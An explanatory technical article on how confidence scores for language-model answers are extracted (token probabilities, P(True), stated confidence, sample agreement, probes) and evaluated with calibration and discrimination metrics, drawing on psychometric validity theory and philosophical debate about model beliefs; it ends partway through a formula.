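# Language model confidence scores: how well they track correctness and how far extraction methods agree

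## How confidence scores are extracted and judged

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Language models produce false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers can tell little about an answer's correctness from its wording. A program that receives a score with each answer can show the answer if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstain or hand the question to a person. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) lists this use, called selective answering, among the main reasons for wanting scores. Scores can also be used to weight votes. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled several solutions to each problem and gave the more confident ones more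 weight, which cut the number of samples needed by over 40% on average. Agents are models that plan and call tools over many steps, and in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) want a score that an agent system can use to decide when to defer, re-plan, ask or stop.

An ordinary classifier's confidence can be read directly from its output. If it sorts film reviews into positive and negative, it computes a probability for each label, and the larger one is its confidence. A language model produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out, many different sequences express the same meaning. The probability of one sequence therefore depends on both the model's confidence in a fact and the number of ways to word it.

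To get around this, researchers have devised many extraction methods, which are procedures that turn a model's output, probabilities or activations into a score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 of them: ten use token probabilities, thirteen use the consistency of repeated responses, and four use the model's own report.

### What the interfaces return

The choice of method also depends on access to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read the text, the probability of each token, and the activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes to produce each token. A commercial interface returns the text and sometimes the logarithms of the token probabilities, or "logprobs".

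Several leading models now come without logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs setting from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so requests to those two must omit the setting. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude. The layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI in July 2025. Later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. The reply, apparently from Google staff, was that this is intended for all 3.X models.

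Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) note in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that, as a result, often only the model's own report and repeated sampling remain. Sampling has limits too. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and recent Claude models reject any value below 1, so researchers cannot measure how agreement between samples varies with temperature on those models.

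Token probabilities, where available, depend on how the developer trained the model. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both change them. In instruction tuning, developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on requests paired with good responses. The model then tends to answer a question, where before it might have continued with more questions. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response people prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the second model.

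### Five ways to score one answer

As an example, a model correctly answers "Rio de Janeiro" to the question "Which city was Brazil's capital before Brasília?" The numbers below for this question are invented.

Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The simplest case is multiple choice. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labelled the options with letters and read off the probability of each letter. Each option then corresponds to a single token, and the prompt lists all the options before the model answers. Without this format, the probability would be split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". If the Brazilian question offers (A) Salvador, (B) Rio de Janeiro and (C) São Paulo, and the model puts 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02 on the letters, the option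 probability of its answer is 0.88.

Without options, the score comes from the whole sequence. Suppose the model gives "Rio" a probability of 0.60, then "de" 0.98 and "Janeiro" 0.99. The product is 0.58. A product shrinks with every further token, so long answers get low scores whether or not they are true. The usual correction is the length-normalized likelihood, which takes the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens:

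c = [p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

Here that is the cube root of 0.58, or 0.83. (Perplexity, which some papers report, is the reciprocal, about 1.20.) The correction introduces its own distortion, because the second and third tokens raise the score from 0.58 to 0.83 while carrying almost no information about Brazilian history. Little else follows "Rio" in this context.

Hobelsberger and colleagues summed the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, capped the sum at its 98th percentile across their test set, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. Each score therefore depends on the other answers in the test set, so a score of 0.8 would match 80% accuracy only by chance.

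P(True) turns the model into a judge of a finished answer. In Kadavath and colleagues' version, a new prompt repeats the question, adds the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the "True" option, which some researchers normalize over the two:

P(True) = p(True) / [p(True) + p(False)]

If the model puts 0.66 on "True", 0.22 on "False" and the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. The extra call takes little compute. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for a 0 or a 1 and used the probability of the 1. They estimated that this added about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, while the reasoning typically runs to hundreds of tokens. Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version that uses more compute because it first shows the model five of its own sampled answers, and the model judged short answers better that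 way.

Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. The model is prompted to give a number from 0 to 100, either with its answer or afterwards, and that number is the score, so a reply of 95 means a confidence of 0.95. In a variant, the model is prompted to give its two or more most likely answers with a probability for each.

Merdjanovska and colleagues observed that the written number discards information, because the model also had probabilities for the digits it did not write. Their "verbalization logprobs" method takes the expected value of each digit:

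c = [10 · E(tens digit) + E(units digit)] / 100

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The score is then (88 + 4.5) / 100 = 0.925 instead of 0.95. This calculation treats the digits as independent, which is not quite true, and again requires token probabilities.

Sample agreement asks the same question N times with some randomness and counts how many samples give the same answer:

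c(v) = (number of samples that give answer v) / N

Suppose ten samples yield "Rio de Janeiro" six times, "Rio" once and "Salvador" three times. Literal matching gives a score of 0.60, but matching by meaning gives 0.70, which is better because "Rio" is the same city. Hobelsberger and colleagues used a graded version, the average similarity over all pairs of samples, and noted that a model gets a high score if it repeats the same wrong answer. A model can also get a low score when its answers are usually right. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, but hardly any two of its samples will agree.

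Semantic entropy summarizes the same kind of samples in a different way. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sets out the computation. Sampled answers go into clusters of equal meaning; the probabilities of the answers in each cluster are added up and normalized, which gives each cluster C a probability P(C); and the score is the Shannon entropy of the clusters:

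SE = −Σ P(C) · ln P(C)

Two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other, according to a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Ten samples can require up to 90 checks, since there are 45 pairs and each is checked in both directions. If an interface doesn't provide probabilities, the share of answers in each cluster can be used instead. In the example, clusters of 0.7 and 0.3 give a semantic entropy (SE) of 0.61. Higher entropy means less certainty, so converting it to a confidence score requires a function that equals 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy rises, such as exp(−SE), which gives 0.54 here.

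The clustering step can decide whether a question is classed as uncertain. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) also drew ten samples, computed the entropy over distinct answers, and treated a question as highly uncertain if the entropy was above 0.89. The Brazilian question has an entropy of 0.90 if "Rio" and "Rio de Janeiro" count as separate answers, which is above that cut-off, but it falls below the cut-off once they are merged.

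A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations. In the linear case, with h as the list of activations at some layer and token, the score is

c = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w · h + b)])

To find the weights w and the constant b, a researcher has the model answer many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the classifier to the labels. If w · h + b is 0.4 for the answer "Rio de Janeiro", the score is 0.60. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". They drew 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled as known and 10 labeled as unknown. They trained the entire model along with the classifier, so it is not strictly a probe. P(IK) also depends only on the question, so it would be the same whether the model then answered Rio or Salvador, while a probe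 placed at the end of the answer can score the two answers differently.

| Extraction method | Invented score | Access needed | Model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, length-normalized | 0.83 | Token probabilities | The answering call only |
| P(True) | 0.75 | Token probabilities | One short extra call |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | Text | The answering call, or one short extra call |
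| Sample agreement | 0.70 | Text | One per sample, here ten |
| Probe | 0.60 | Activations | The answering call only, after training on marked answers |

On classification tasks, where an answer is just a label, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that asking for a stated confidence cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone, and measuring agreement among four samples cost 4.0 times as much. A long chain of reasoning in the answer seems to make the relative overhead of stating confidence much smaller, but not that of sampling.

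A system that answers only when the score is above 0.8 would show "Rio de Janeiro" under the first and third methods and withhold it under the other three. Real methods also disagree, though these invented numbers can't be used to estimate by how much. Some disagreement is expected because the scores concern different things: the probability of one wording, a judgment of a finished answer, the chance that the answer comes up again, or how closely the activations resemble those behind earlier correct answers. Some methods also combine families. CoCoA, one of the four that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested, multiplies the negative log-likelihood of an answer by its average dissimilarity from other samples, so uncertainty is high only when both are high.

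### Calibration and discrimination

One answer isn't enough to show which of the five scores was best. Rio is the correct answer, but a score of 0.60 would still be reasonable if 60% of answers with that score were correct. A method has to be judged over many answers, and on two separate properties.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale they use. A model that always gives 70% as its confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its right and wrong answers all get the same score, so nobody could use the score to decide which answers to check.

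The ten invented answers below, seven of them right, put that constant score next to one that varies.

| Answer | Varying score | Constant score | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |

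Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With one bin for each value, the varying score has gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The first gap comes from five answers scored 0.9, of which four were right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.22. The constant score has an ECE of 0, so it is better by this measure.

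ECE depends on how predictions are binned, even when the model and its scores stay the same. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Hobelsberger and colleagues used ten bins of equal width. With two bins of five answers each, the varying score's ECE drops from 0.22 to 0.06, because the overconfidence on answers 9 and 10 cancels most of the underconfidence on answers 6 to 8. ECE values are therefore hard to compare between papers that bin differently.

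AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. All seven right answers score higher than the two wrong answers at 0.4, which gives 14 points. Four right answers tie with the wrong answer at 0.9 and three score lower, which gives 2 more points. The AUROC is therefore 16/21, or 0.76. The constant score ties in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

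AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every varying score leaves the AUROC at 0.76 but raises the ECE from 0.22 to 0.41. In a real experiment, Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) classifier, trained on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on Lambada, a test in which the model completes a passage.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

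Brier = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The varying score gets 0.144 and the constant one 0.210, so the ranking by ECE is reversed. Grouping the answers by score shows why. Write c_k for the score of group k, a_k for its accuracy and ā for the overall accuracy:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k / n) · (c_k − a_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / n) · (a_k − ā)²

uncertainty = ā · (1 − ā)

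Reliability measures calibration error, so 0 is best. Resolution is higher when a score separates the answers into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both scores. The varying score has a reliability of 0.064 and a resolution of 0.130, so its Brier score is 0.064 − 0.130 + 0.210 = 0.144. The constant score has 0 for both reliability and resolution, so its Brier score is 0.210.

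Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, point out that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. But a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by reporting the overall average accuracy for every answer.

The risk-coverage curve shows most directly how well a score supports selective answering. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers at a given threshold, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With the varying score, a threshold of 0.4 gives 100% coverage and 30% risk, 0.7 gives 80% coverage and 12.5% risk, and 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk. Risk is higher at the strictest threshold than at the middle one because the confident mistake in row 5 is a larger share of the remaining answers. With the constant score, the system can only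 answer everything at 30% risk or answer nothing.

Some papers plot the same curve as accuracy against the share of rejected answers, and summarize it by the area underneath. A threshold can't separate answers with tied scores, so it must keep or reject them together. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence on a set of film-review sentences, it gave only eight different values, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95%. Rejecting the 23.6% of answers with the lowest scores brought accuracy to 97.9%. The next available threshold brought accuracy above 98%, but rejected 39.7% of answers.

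How such widely spaced points are joined greatly affects a method's score. Straight lines include results at thresholds the method does not have, which steps avoid. Averaged over four datasets, agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683). Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, and the argument for them seems convincing. Older comparisons that used straight lines therefore probably overstate how well stated confidence and sample agreement perform.

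All these measures pool answers to different questions, so a score can do well on them even if it depends only on the question. Xia and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Every answer to a question, right or wrong, got the same score, equal to the chance of answering that question correctly. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. It would help a system decide which questions to pass to a human, but it would be useless for picking the best of several answers to one question.

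Taubenfeld and colleagues needed scores that distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which they measured separately from calibration. Their measure, within-question discrimination, is the share of such right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Of their four methods, asking the model for a bare 0 or 1 gave the best calibration (an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling), but its within-question discrimination was 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. P(True) had an ECE of 0.030 and within-question discrimination of 62.3%. In the weighted vote, with ten samples per question, P(True) saved 46% of the computation and the bare 0 or 1 saved 10%.

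Confidence is harder to judge for agents, because what matters is often whether a whole run of steps succeeds. If a run has two steps, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 90%, the share of runs that succeed can range from 80%, when the two errors never occur in the same run, to 90%, when they always do. Multiplying the two scores gives 81%, which is correct only when the errors are independent. Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were linked in the recorded runs of four models.

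## What agreement between scores can and cannot show

The five invented scores for "Rio de Janeiro" ran from 0.60 to 0.95. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) observe in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* that researchers often treat stated confidence, probes and sample agreement as interchangeable estimates of one underlying state. If they were, the scores should at least rise and fall together across questions. But we need further assumptions to conclude that at least one of two scores is invalid when they correlate weakly, or that both are valid when they correlate strongly.

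### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as honesty, which nobody can observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that different ways of measuring the same trait should agree. They called this convergent validity and distinguished it from reliability, which is agreement between two very similar measurements. Asking a model for its confidence twice in the same words tests reliability, while comparing its stated confidence with a probe's score tests convergent validity.

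They also required discriminant validity, which means a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of other traits. Checking both requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, using peer ratings and a word-association test. For each trait, the two measures correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, probably because children who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything.

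Comparisons of confidence scores rarely seem to include a second trait, such as how familiar a topic is. A researcher could ask a model to rate its confidence and the topic's familiarity from 0 to 100, then measure confidence again by how often the model's sampled answers agree, and familiarity by counting web pages. If stated confidence correlated more with stated familiarity than with sample agreement, it would probably reflect the model's habits in giving numbers more than its confidence.

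Campbell and Fiske found that two methods of measuring one trait often fail to converge, and they listed three possible explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. If confidence is not a single thing, the different confidence scores have no common quantity to measure.

### Why two useful scores can disagree

For selective answering, what matters is how each score correlates with correctness, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Call these correlations r₁ and r₂. Rescale both scores and correctness (Y) to have mean 0 and variance 1, and split each score into a part proportional to correctness and a remainder uncorrelated with it:

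S₁ = r₁ · Y + √(1 − r₁²) · E₁

S₂ = r₂ · Y + √(1 − r₂²) · E₂

The correlation between the scores is the average of S₁ · S₂. Writing ρ for the correlation between the two remainders, this comes to

r₁₂ = r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) · ρ

Since ρ lies between −1 and 1, the limits are

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) ≤ r₁₂ ≤ r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this proof and shows that both limits can be reached. If two scores each correlate at 0.4 with correctness, the correlation between them is r₁₂ = 0.16 + 0.84ρ, which can be anything from −0.68 to 1. A score that correlates at 0.4 with correctness can still be useful, since it has an AUROC of 0.73 if half the answers are right and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Two scores with the same correlation with correctness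 are certain to correlate positively with each other only if that correlation is above 0.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92 on the same assumptions.

In a small example that reaches the lower limit, 50 of 100 answers are right, 25 contain a wrong date and 25 contain a wrong name. Score A is 0 for the answers with wrong dates and 1 for all others. Score B is 0 for the answers with wrong names and 1 for all others. Each score has an AUROC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.58 with correctness, but the correlation between the two scores is −0.33. A system that answered only when both scores were 1 would make no mistakes.

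Two scores can reach the upper limit just as easily. Suppose both equal the true chance that each answer is right, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each score again correlates at 0.58 with correctness, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right is sometimes wrong. But the two scores now correlate perfectly with each other.

### Why agreement can mislead

The same formula limits what a high correlation can show. If two scores correlate at 0.4 with correctness and at 0.70 with each other, their shared link to correctness contributes 0.16 of the 0.70 and the remainders contribute 0.54. The remainders may be correlated because both scores track the chance of being right, as in the last example, or because both make the same errors. The correlation between the scores can't distinguish these two explanations. If one score correlates at 0.4 with correctness and a second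 correlates at 0.9 with the first, the second's correlation with correctness could be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76.

Campbell and Fiske quote the philosopher A. J. Ayer on historians, who can trust an account when numerous independent sources agree on it. Agreement would add little if all the sources had copied one chronicle. Confidence scores for an answer usually come from one model trained on one body of text, so an error in that text can raise all the scores for a wrong answer. If most of the text gives the wrong birth year for a minor painter, the model may put a probability of 0.97 on that year, repeat it in ten samples out of ten, and state 95% confidence.

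Differences in difficulty between datasets can also produce agreement. If two scores are both 0.9 for every answer in an easy dataset and 0.2 for every answer in a hard one, they correlate perfectly over the pooled data, yet neither can rank two answers from the same dataset. Ghosh and colleagues found that the pooled correlation between stated confidence and a probe was 0.086 for the raw scores and 0.83 after they calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and dataset. They attribute most of the 0.83 to differences in difficulty. Correlations within a dataset are therefore much more informative than pooled ones.

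### Noise, saturation and different targets

A low correlation can have causes that don't count against either score. One is random noise, whose effect the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

r_observed = r_true · √(R₁ · R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning each score's correlation with a repeat measurement of itself. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38, and a true correlation of 1 appears as about 0.63.

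Sample agreement is noisy because it estimates a proportion from a few samples. If the true share of samples that match the scored answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, N samples give a reliability of N / (N + 2), which is 0.67 for four samples and 0.83 for ten.

Dividing an observed correlation by √(R₁ · R₂) estimates the true correlation, but only if the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other. The noise can be related when both scores come from the same sampled answer. The correction also depends on what researchers repeat to measure reliability. Token confidence is practically identical when computed twice for the same prompt and answer, so it looks perfectly reliable, although rewording the question can change it. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, an update of Campbell and Fiske's framework, deals with measurement error more systematically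 by comparing traits using latent correlations, which come from a model that fits several indicators together.

Some variation between repeats comes from differences in the model's reasoning rather than noise in the usual sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A confidence stated after one chain of reasoning can therefore differ from the agreement among ten other chains, since each chain gives the model different text to work from.

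Saturation also lowers correlations. Ghosh and colleagues collected 15,000 numerical confidences, of which 13,121 were 90 or higher. Suppose one score ranks ten answers from 1 to 10, while another gives 60 to the lowest-ranked answer and 95 to the other nine. The two scores never put a pair of answers in opposite orders, but their correlation is only 0.52. Human self-ratings showed the same problem in one assessment that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed. They agreed less well with ratings by others, partly because people rated themselves so favourably that the range of the self-ratings shrank.

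Saturation has the opposite effect when scores are compared by the gap between them instead of by their correlation. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tested a Qwen reasoning model on pairs of questions with the same meaning. Sample agreement differed by 0.163 on average between the two wordings. The saturated scores (stated confidence and P(True)) looked far more consistent, with a difference of about 0.025, but only because they were nearly always close to 1. On factual questions, they barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

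The scores may also estimate different things: the probability of a wording, of a meaning, or of being correct. The last two are the hardest to tell apart, and Matta and colleagues define them separately. A model's credence in an answer is its degree of belief that the answer is correct, and its generation distribution is the share of samples in which it gives that answer. Credence reflects uncertainty about the world, while the spread of samples comes from random choices during decoding. Sampling-based methods treat the two as equal, an assumption that Matta and colleagues call "sampling faithfulness".

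Training that rewards only correct answers should break this assumption by pushing sample agreement above credence. Suppose a model's credence is 0.6 in Rio and 0.4 in Salvador. If it always answers Rio, its sample agreement is 1.0 and, by its own credences, it will be right 60% of the time. If it answers Rio in 60% of samples and Salvador in the rest, it satisfies sampling faithfulness but will be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). For the model that always answers Rio, a stated confidence of 0.6 would disagree with sample agreement but would be the better report of its credence.

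Matta and colleagues also looked for violations of probability theory. They used questions that take two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Once the model has the answer to the first step, the rest can't be harder than the whole question, so confidence should not fall, but sample agreement fell in 31.0% of cases. They note that the model's beliefs may be incoherent or that sampling may not reflect them. Noise must also explain some cases, because with 16 samples an estimate of a true share of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.11.

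### Whether models have degrees of belief

The discussion so far has assumed that a model has a credence for the scores to measure, which Keeling and Street (2024) question in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They conclude that most researchers who write that a model is 75% confident mean it literally. They argue that the phrase can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because the claims are about films or medicine, not about which token comes next. Researchers also want more than calibrated numbers, since many say they want honest models, and a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person.

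Keeling and Street find the case that such credences exist plausible but inconclusive. They set aside a model's own reports of confidence because the model learned to imitate people who make such reports. The better argument is that credences would explain abilities such as navigating a simulated space from text commands, though learned statistical patterns might explain those too. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, which suggests that models represent something related to truth. This need not be a belief, because a probe would also succeed if it detected something like a desire that happened to correlate with truth.

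Keeling and Street's last argument is that the usual techniques could fail even if credences exist. A stated confidence is one random draw from several numbers the model might have given. The spread of repeated answers depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature and top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. A top-p close to 0 makes nearly any model look consistent. They suggest setting both temperature and top-p to 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, but say no one has yet explained why the spread should match credence.

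For token probabilities, they look for a "bridge principle" that would turn the probability of a token into a credence in a proposition. They reject three versions:

| Proposed credence | Why Keeling and Street reject it |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | It leaves out "sure" and other ways of agreeing |
| Total probability of all ways of agreeing | Irrelevant tokens take some of the probability, so agreement and denial don't sum to 1 |
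| Agreement divided by agreement plus denial | It ignores "probably", "unsure" and other intermediate answers |

The last has the same form as normalized P(True). Even a version that included "probably" would have to combine the probability of the word with the degree of confidence it expresses. It would also have to account for how rewording a question can change the probabilities.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Randomness makes a stated number noisy, but the number still carries information, and Keeling and Street accept that averaging many reports might help. A prompt that permits only "True" or "False" removes most of the intermediate answers, though the score still depends on wording. A more serious problem is the lack of an explanation for why any of these scores should track credence.

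Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, consisting of one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

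They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the belief about each case. The chance of a "yes" to decision j must rise with z:

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(x) means ln[x / (1 − x)]. For the most capable models, a hidden number z, inferred from some outputs, predicted the other outputs well. It ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% by chance, and explained 60–90% of the variance. Weak models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance.

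This is strong evidence that the text outputs of capable models converge, and it weakens the case for dismissing stated confidence as mere imitation. It doesn't settle whether the extraction methods converge. All 16 outputs were written replies to similar prompts, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than agreement with activations or token probabilities would be. The beliefs were also about outside events, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, rather than whether the model's own answer was right. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the models believe anything, and accept that a sceptic could grant every prediction and still deny it.

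*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gives contrary evidence. It found that models became confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and lost confidence when given irrelevant evidence, which an ideal Bayesian reasoner would ignore. People fall short of that ideal too. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts an exchange in which an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that people's beliefs are not clearly consistent either, and that much research shows the answers depend on how one asks. The reply seems fair, since dependence on the method can't by itself rule out belief, but such dependence does make any single reading less trustworthy.

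Philosophers have also proposed tests that go beyond behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use by the model in producing its output. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied them and found that large models did well on accuracy and use but only moderately on coherence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main philosophical theories of representation. That supports the existence of beliefs more than any particular way of measuring their strength. The measurement of strength is the part of Keeling and Street's argument that matters most for confidence scores.

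Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue, more radically, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. On that view, a stated confidence of 95% has no literal meaning. Stated confidence could still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is all that selective answering requires, just as a barometer reading can predict rain without being a belief about the weather.

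## How strongly the scores correlate on the same questions

Researchers have compared stated confidence with token confidence more often than any other pair of scores. Most report Spearman's ρ, which correlates the ranks of two scores, so it doesn't depend on how each is scaled. Others report Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation. Both run from −1 to 1, and unrelated scores give values near 0.

### Stated confidence and token confidence

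Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, tested GPT-4, three versions of GPT-3, and two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, on five sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, riddles and science. They calculated token confidence as the probability of the chosen option's letter divided by the total probability of all the options' letters. To get a stated confidence, they gave the model the question, the options and its answer in a new prompt and asked how certain it was of "the model's answer". They used the third person to make the model less likely to favour its own answer. The reply had to be one of six phrases, from "very certain" (scored 1.0) to "very uncertain" (scored 0).

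GPT-4 had the strongest correlations, with ρ between 0.35 and 0.47 depending on the question set and a reported average of 0.42. The version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40, the version with only instruction tuning had 0.13 to 0.19, and the earliest version had about 0. Training on human feedback may therefore strengthen the correlation, but GPT-4 differs from the other models in more than its feedback training, so the cause can't be determined from these four models.

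The two small open models had correlations between −0.14 and 0.15. Some of their replies contained no usable rating because Phi-2 gave several ratings at once and Zephyr repeated the answer options. The low correlations therefore partly reflect trouble following the instructions. Kumar and colleagues give no confidence intervals and mark every coefficient as significant at p < 0.01, which can't be right for Phi-2's 0.00 on the riddles. A correlation that small would be significant at that level only with over 250,000 questions.

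GPT-4's certainty rating was sometimes higher than its token confidence and sometimes lower. Asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, it chose "teeth" with a token confidence of 0.69, then rated the answer "very certain". Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", it chose "School" with a token confidence of 0.99, then gave a certainty rating equivalent to 0.20. The second pair of scores makes some sense, because "School" is clearly the best option on the list but nobody could be sure that it is true.

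The wording of the confidence prompt had little effect on the average correlation. Kumar and colleagues tried five wordings on the RLHF version of GPT-3, and the average across the question sets stayed between 0.28 and 0.32. The correlation varied more on individual sets, for example from 0.13 to 0.26 on one set of science questions.

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used questions without answer options. Some were real Google searches, and others asked for the parents or children of named people. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model gave a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain", and token confidence was calculated from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. All eight correlations between stated certainty and token confidence were positive,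 ranging from 0.13 to 0.38. Each set had over a thousand questions, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 or less, so the spread between sets is not just noise.

A score with only two values can't correlate perfectly with a continuous one, which makes these coefficients look lower than they should. If a share p of the answers gets "uncertain", the highest possible value is

ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p))

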